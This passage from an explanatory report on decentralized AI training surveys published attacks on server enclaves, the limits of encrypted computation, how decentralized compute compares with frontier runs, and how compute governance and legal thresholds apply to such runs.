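The table combines the researchers' findings with accounts from Intel, Keysight (2025), SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* and SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. SGX, Intel's older enclave system, protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Memory | Equipment cost | What the researchers achieved |
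|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | About $50 | Read and changed memory protected by SGX |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Extracted an SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Extracted the key behind SGX and TDX attestation, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Took full control of TDX virtual machines and forged their attestations; achieved less on AMD |

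All four attacks require someone to open the server and install the interposer. According to Schneier (*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), TEE.fail takes three minutes but also requires control of the operating system's kernel. DDRop requires control of the server's software too. Earlier DDR5 attacks needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice, while DDRop uses a small board that runs at full speed (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, *DDRop*, 2026).

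Stolen attestation keys are the greatest threat to a training run. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), said that such a key lets any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". Chuang and colleagues used a stolen Intel key and a GPU attestation from another computer to pass Nvidia's checks while running GPU work with no protection. An organizer who trusted those attestations would send the checkpoint key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

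The chip makers do not promise to stop such attacks. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) for planning no fix. Both companies took the same position on DDRop. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude "sophisticated physical attacks" from what Nvidia's system covers, yet they also list protection against memory interposers among its goals. "Sophisticated" overstates the difficulty of TEE.fail, since a hobbyist can build the equipment for under $1,000.

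A software update can't solve the problem either. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update could not change the memory encryption of existing processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic for now.

### When the owner is the suspect

Chip makers designed server enclaves for data centers, where a customer wants protection from the cloud company's software and from hackers who take it over, but relies on the company to guard the building. Chuang and colleagues point out that permissionless networks use enclaves so that nobody has to trust a machine's operator. The operator can open the server in private, work on it for as long as necessary and control its operating system from the start.

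In a data-parallel run, one successful attack would reveal the entire model. If each of 70 contributors had a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one did would be

1 − 0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 51%

If the model is split across machines, the same attack would reveal only one stage. But a stolen key can also sign false reports for other machines, so an attacker might use it to rejoin under new identities and collect the remaining stages.

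An organizer could admit only machines in guarded data centers, or only processors on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are introducing such checks. Guarding the machines would make it much harder to install an interposer, and an approved list would make a key stolen from an unlisted processor useless. But the run would depend on data-center companies and whoever keeps the list, and people with machines at home could not join.

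Checking where a machine is may also be difficult. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that rely on attestation. An attacker can let the organizer check a genuine enclave, then divert the connection to a compromised machine. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

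Some attacks need no physical access. An owner also controls the server's firmware, which runs before the operating system loads. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, an attack that uses this control to read and change the memory of AMD's confidential virtual machines and forge their attestations. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*, the attack worked every time, and AMD issued firmware updates. XCA's *Mior* (2026), disclosed in September, describes another software-only attack on the same part of the processor with similar results. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports using software alone to extract a root secret used for attestation from AMD's EPYC Milan processors.

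Firmware updates can fix some of these vulnerabilities, and organizers can refuse machines that haven't installed them, but neither measure can recover weights that an owner copied before the update.

### Calculating with numbers that stay hidden

Homomorphic encryption lets a machine add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only someone with the key can read the results. If an organizer encrypted both the weights and the training text, a contributor could compute an update without seeing either. The organizer would not have to trust the chip or its owner to keep the model secret.

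The main obstacle is speed. *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) sped up encrypted fine-tuning of a small BERT-style language model by redesigning its slowest parts. *FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning a two-layer model of this kind, in batches of 16 texts, in 650 seconds, eight times as fast as the best earlier system.

An ordinary GPU processes one such batch in well under a tenth of a second. If the 650 seconds cover a single batch, encryption makes the work at least 6,500 times slower. By this rough estimate, one 20-minute round of Covenant-72B would take about three months, as long as the entire run. Covenant-72B also has 80 layers instead of two.

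Multi-party computation hides a number by splitting it into shares held by several machines. To hide a weight of 0.7 from two machines, an organizer could give one a random number such as 5.2 and the other 0.7 − 5.2 = −4.5. Neither share alone reveals the weight, but their sum does. Real systems use modular arithmetic, which makes each share look random. The machines can add hidden numbers without communicating, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them.

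Early systems trained image classifiers this way. *CryptGPU* (2021) trained AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, 36 times as fast as an earlier system while keeping both the model and the data hidden. *Spin* (Jiang, Song and colleagues, 2024) trained image models up to twice as fast as competing systems. It also produced answers with a transformer of 18.9 million weights, about 1/3,850 as many as Covenant-72B has, but did not train it. These speedups are relative to other hidden computations, so they don't show how much slower the method is than ordinary training.

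The messages would take much longer over the internet. Jiang and colleagues used special network cards that data centers use for fast connections, while Pluralis allows contributors' machines up to 80 milliseconds to send a signal and receive a reply. If a training step required 1,000 such exchanges one after another, the machines could spend 80 seconds waiting.

The method also requires that participants don't combine their shares. *CrypTen* (Knott, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) further assumes that everyone follows the protocol, though participants may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Spin still works when most participants are dishonest, but someone who controls every machine can add up the shares and read the weights. In a permissionless run, one person could control every machine by using several accounts.

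## Whether a closed or dangerous model could be trained this way

Neither enclaves nor encrypted computation can yet hide a large model from the owner of a machine that trains it. An organizer can still vet contributors, split the model across machines, or require guarded machines. Whether these measures are enough depends on who wants to steal the model. How much anyone wants it depends largely on how capable it is, and therefore on how much computation the run can gather.

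### The distance to the frontier

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. The forward pass uses two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass uses about twice as many. For Covenant-72B, this gives

6 × 72.7 billion weights × 1.1 trillion tokens ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. That is roughly a thousand times as much. There seems to be no public estimate for the closed models of 2026, which may well have used more.

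The number of weights alone is a poor measure of a training run's scale. Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it trained on only 1.1 billion tokens and so took about 7 × 10²⁰ operations, some 700 times fewer than Covenant-72B. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims the record for decentralized training with a model of 107 billion weights from July 2025, but it compares that model with Covenant-72B by number of weights, not by computation. In March 2026, the company began training the model again, this time in public.

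Covenant-72B's network was also slower than Epoch estimated. In December 2025, Epoch put its effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, about 300 times slower than a leading data center. At that speed, the run would have taken six days. It took about 90, so the average speed was about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, closer to 5,000 times slower than the data center. Epoch may have used the hardware's peak speed.

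Epoch found that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs had recently grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in five and a half years, around mid-2031. Runs since then have fallen short of the trend, which implied a roughly tenfold rise in the record by October 2026, although one large run could still restore it. Epoch estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations. Covenant-72B, finished in March 2026, falls inside that range, and Pluralis-8B took about 3 × 10²².

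### What limits their size

A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second. Epoch calculates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take 5,000 years over such links with ordinary step-by-step averaging.

The methods for exchanging less data change this a great deal. Epoch starts from INTELLECT-1, which took 6 × 10²² operations. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model eight times as large. A larger model should also train on proportionally more text, so the computation could grow 64-fold. Exchanging data while the GPUs work would allow another doubling in size, or four times the computation. Together, these steps give

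6 × 10²² × 64 × 4 ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations

or about a thirtieth of Grok 4. SparseLoCo compresses updates another four to five times, which by the same reasoning would nearly close the gap. Epoch concludes that bandwidth probably won't limit these runs soon, but warns that nobody has tested many of the methods at scale or in combination.

Adding contributors also makes each operation less useful. Epoch cites results in which going from one DiLoCo worker to eight reduced model quality as much as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 workers would need about six times the computation of a central run to reach equal quality.

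Gathering the machines looks harder than connecting them. A run of Grok 4's size, lasting as long as Covenant-72B's, would need about 17,000 servers with eight B200 GPUs each. At $50 an hour per server, it would cost $1.9 billion, assuming no loss of efficiency. Covenant's averaging method would also fail, because each contributor downloads every selected update, and 17,000 updates of 2 GB would total 34 TB every 20 minutes.

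Epoch considered two precedents, Folding@home and the Bitcoin network. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. A hundred days at that speed gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4. Kryś, Sharma and Egan caution in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that protein simulation and AI training are very different workloads, so the speeds are not directly comparable. Bitcoin miners have invested about $30 billion in their machines. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI data center, enough for about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, but the miners had a proven way to earn back their investment.

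From these cases, Epoch estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold in the coming years but still not reach the frontier this decade. Epoch researcher Ege Erdil, quoted in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, considers frontier training on ordinary computers almost impossible. When he said this, the largest model trained over a decentralized network had 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B has since shown that far larger ones are practical, but its contributors used data-center servers, so it doesn't contradict his claim about ordinary computers.

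### Two plans for larger runs

After INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect trained its next model in a single data center. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Prime Intellect started from GLM-4.5-Air, an existing open model, and did both the fine-tuning and the reinforcement learning on one cluster of 512 H200 GPUs over two months. Epoch expects this success to prepare the way for larger decentralized runs. The run shows that the company's reinforcement-learning software works at that scale, but it did not test the checks on outsiders because no outsiders took part.

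The other plan was for a trillion-weight model on Bittensor's subnet 3, which Covenant AI left in April 2026. Jacob Steeves rebuilt the subnet as Teutonic, and TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live* quotes him as writing, "We are going to train 1 Trillion." BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a post by a company that sells blockchain services, gave the date as mid-to-late May. With Covenant-72B's compression and the same number of contributors, each round's updates would have totaled about 470 GB. A contributor with a gigabit-per-second connection would have spent about an hour downloading them after every 20 minutes of training.

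The run does not appear to have taken place. Instead, Teutonic held a competition from 2 June to 10 August. According to Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page for the finished model, each miner took the current best model, the "king", and trained it further however they liked. The miner's version replaced the king only if it had a lower loss on the same texts, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance. Miners challenged the king 2,163 times and won 203. The final model has 8.6 billion weights.

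Dendrite Holdings names the 191st king, from 1 August, as the best model. Each of the 12 later kings beat its predecessor in the loss test, so winning the test did not always mean a model was better overall. Gauntlet's loss test has the same weakness.

Teutonic-I averaged 62.3% on 11 benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which has eight times as many weights. Nobody has independently reproduced the scores, and the page does not say whether anyone checked the training text for benchmark questions.

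Unlike in the runs described so far, miners in this competition also do not pool their machines within a training step, so a trillion-weight version would need miners who could each train a trillion weights alone. The next model looks more modest. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a model with 110 billion weights, about 7.3 billion of them active per token. All the weights were still random numbers.

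### What a company could keep secret

A company that sells access to a model needs to protect its weights, and usually its training data and methods too. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sorts defenses into five levels by the attackers they can stop. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, the company led by co-author Dan Lahav.

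A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes security level 1 as protection against amateurs only. Level 3 should withstand criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 should protect a company that is a priority target of a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires level 5 to withstand attackers whose expertise is years ahead of anything public.

The table applies these levels to the arrangements discussed earlier. The last column is a rough judgment based on the known attacks, not a rating by RAND.

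| Arrangement | Weights | Training data | Methods | Attackers it might stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved contributors, full model each | Every contributor has them | Contributors see their share | Contributors run the code | Outside amateurs; not insiders |
| Split model, open to strangers | One stage each, but attackers may collect the rest | Hidden if the operator keeps the first and last stages, apart from what activations reveal | Contributors see the design of their stage | Lone amateurs |
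| Enclaves on contributors' premises | Hidden until someone breaks the enclave | Same | Same, if the organizer encrypts the program | Amateurs without hardware skills |
| Enclaves in guarded data centers with approved operators | Hidden from most staff | Same | Same | Possibly criminals and some insiders; not states |
| The company's own sites | Company staff only | Company staff only | Company staff only | Depends on the company |

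Approving contributors helps less than it seems to, because every approved contributor becomes an insider who could leak the model. INTELLECT-1 had 30 providers. With that many, keeping the chance of a leak below 1% would require each provider's chance of leaking to be below about 1 in 3,000.

Splitting a model gives each contributor less to steal, but an attacker could collect all the parts by joining at each stage. For Orion-100B, one A100 in each of its 16 stages would cost only about $20 an hour, if the organizers let outsiders in and the attacker could get a place in every stage. Changing the weights at the boundaries between stages would not stop someone who holds all the stages at once. Enclaves on a contributor's premises fall short of level 3 because cheap equipment can break them. Guards would make such attacks harder, but chip makers don't promise that enclaves will withstand them,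 so level 5 is out of reach.

Methods are the hardest to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Some of this knowledge can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. RAND contrasts this with weights, which a company can keep in one place and guard. A data-parallel run loses that advantage because it copies the weights to every contributor, and it hands out the training code as well.

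A company that wants to train a model secretly on scattered machines can own all the machines and use the same low-communication methods without giving outsiders access to the weights. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, though Epoch expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centers before they try this. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across several data centers, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Recruiting outsiders to train a closed model therefore offers little except cheaper hardware, which companies with frontier budgets don't need.

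### Training out of sight

A government that wants to control dangerous AI can monitor large data centers, which are few and easy to find. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that limits on training work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models below the limit stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition because someone could split a large run across many small clusters that are each legal.

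Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares it to splitting bank deposits to stay under a reporting limit. Cloud companies could spot it by comparing which addresses their customers' machines contact, but only if they shared that information.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers a strict version of such controls. It assumes connections of 100 megabits a second, at most 16 H100 GPUs or their equivalent per site, two years of training, and a government that searches for hidden sites through power use, satellite images and inspections. A site with 16 H100s, running at 30% of its theoretical peak speed, performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in two years. In theory, 330 such sites, with 5,300 GPUs in total, would reach 10²⁶ operations, though the slow connections would waste some of that computation.

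*The Closing Window* suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. This would work against data-parallel runs but not pipeline-parallel ones, since Orion-100B needed only one 80 GB GPU per stage. Pipeline-parallel runs would be easier to notice, however, because their traffic is constant. The machines in INTELLECT-1, a data-parallel run, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues note that an evader could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. *The Closing Window* also proposes that internet providers or intelligence agencies look for hidden runs, but concedes that skilled adversaries might fool the providers.

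Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that these fears are overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier models, even counting all their sites, so governments have few companies to monitor. Cloud companies already record what their customers use. Milton Mueller, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts the whole approach of governing AI through computing power, because he regards AI computing as ordinary distributed computing, which a government could govern only by controlling all of it.

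Heim and Pilz have the better case for now, at least for pre-training at frontier scale. Their argument weakens as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training, because the machines running it rarely need to communicate. Transformer makes the same point, but Erdil calls the effect highly uncertain.

An open run is also hard to keep secret. The organizers have to advertise to recruit strangers, and Covenant-72B's contributors posted the locations of their updates on a public blockchain. Someone training a dangerous model in secret would need to own or rent all the machines instead of drawing on volunteers. Low-communication methods might help one well-funded group do this. Permissionless runs raise a different concern, which is that they might spread a dangerous model trained in public.

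### What the legal thresholds would catch

Current laws use the amount of computation as a sign of how capable a model is. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. European Commission guidelines treat 10²³ operations as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties than systemic risk does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning.

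| Run | Operations | Above 10²³ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | No | No | No |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Yes | No | No |
| Consilience, if it reaches its planned 20 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | No | No |
| 100 days at Folding@home's peak speed | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
| Trillion-weight model with Covenant-72B's ratio of tokens to weights | 9 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | No |
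| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of the decentralized runs so far would therefore have reached the higher thresholds. The trillion-weight row assumes that every weight is used for every token, but a model like Teutonic-II, with 7.3 billion active weights, would need more than 200 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it judges the model capable enough.

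For models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the AI Act requires the provider to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The organizer of a permissionless run would probably struggle to do that for servers it doesn't own. The provider may also be hard to identify. Covenant AI was an identifiable company, but Kryś and colleagues expect that a fully peer-to-peer run would have no obvious party to hold responsible.

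Training computation is also an imperfect measure of a model's danger. Kryś and colleagues point out that post-training, which improves an existing model, suits scattered machines especially well. A group could start from a strong open model, as Prime Intellect did with INTELLECT-3, and add abilities with a fraction of the original computation. This seems a more likely route to a dangerous model than pre-training one over the internet.

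### If an open run produced a dangerous model

If tests partway through a permissionless run showed that the model could help someone build a weapon, the organizers could stop training, but others could continue it from the last checkpoint. BlockEden.xyz reports that community miners restarted Covenant AI's three subnets from its public code after the company left. According to TAO Daily, subnet 3 came back because Steeves replaced its design, so its restart still depended on one influential person.

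Kryś and colleagues call this the "no off-switch" problem and write that the decentralized AI community recognizes it but has no clear solution. They add that governments still have some control, because running a powerful model for many users takes specialized hardware, most of it in data centers that governments can reach. This limits large-scale misuse more than misuse by a single group, which could run a model of Covenant-72B's size on one rented server.

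INTELLECT-2's developers also see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger. Kryś and colleagues list the spread of power among the benefits of decentralization, along with access to private data that its owners would not send to an AI company. They take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. They write that governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

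Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in his newsletter Import AI in April 2025 that decentralized training would "alter the political economy of superintelligence". He predicted a run of 70 to 100 billion weights by December of that year. Covenant-72B was under way by then and finished three months later. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, Clark has since called the method a "political technology", meaning it lets people outside the largest companies take part.

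Openness can also allow scrutiny that a closed company would refuse. Anyone could download and test Covenant-72B's intermediate checkpoints, and could in principle have spotted a dangerous ability as it developed. But nobody had a duty to run such tests, and publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that other information about it is public. Teutonic-I's page does not name the 12 datasets used in the competition, and it documents no safety training.
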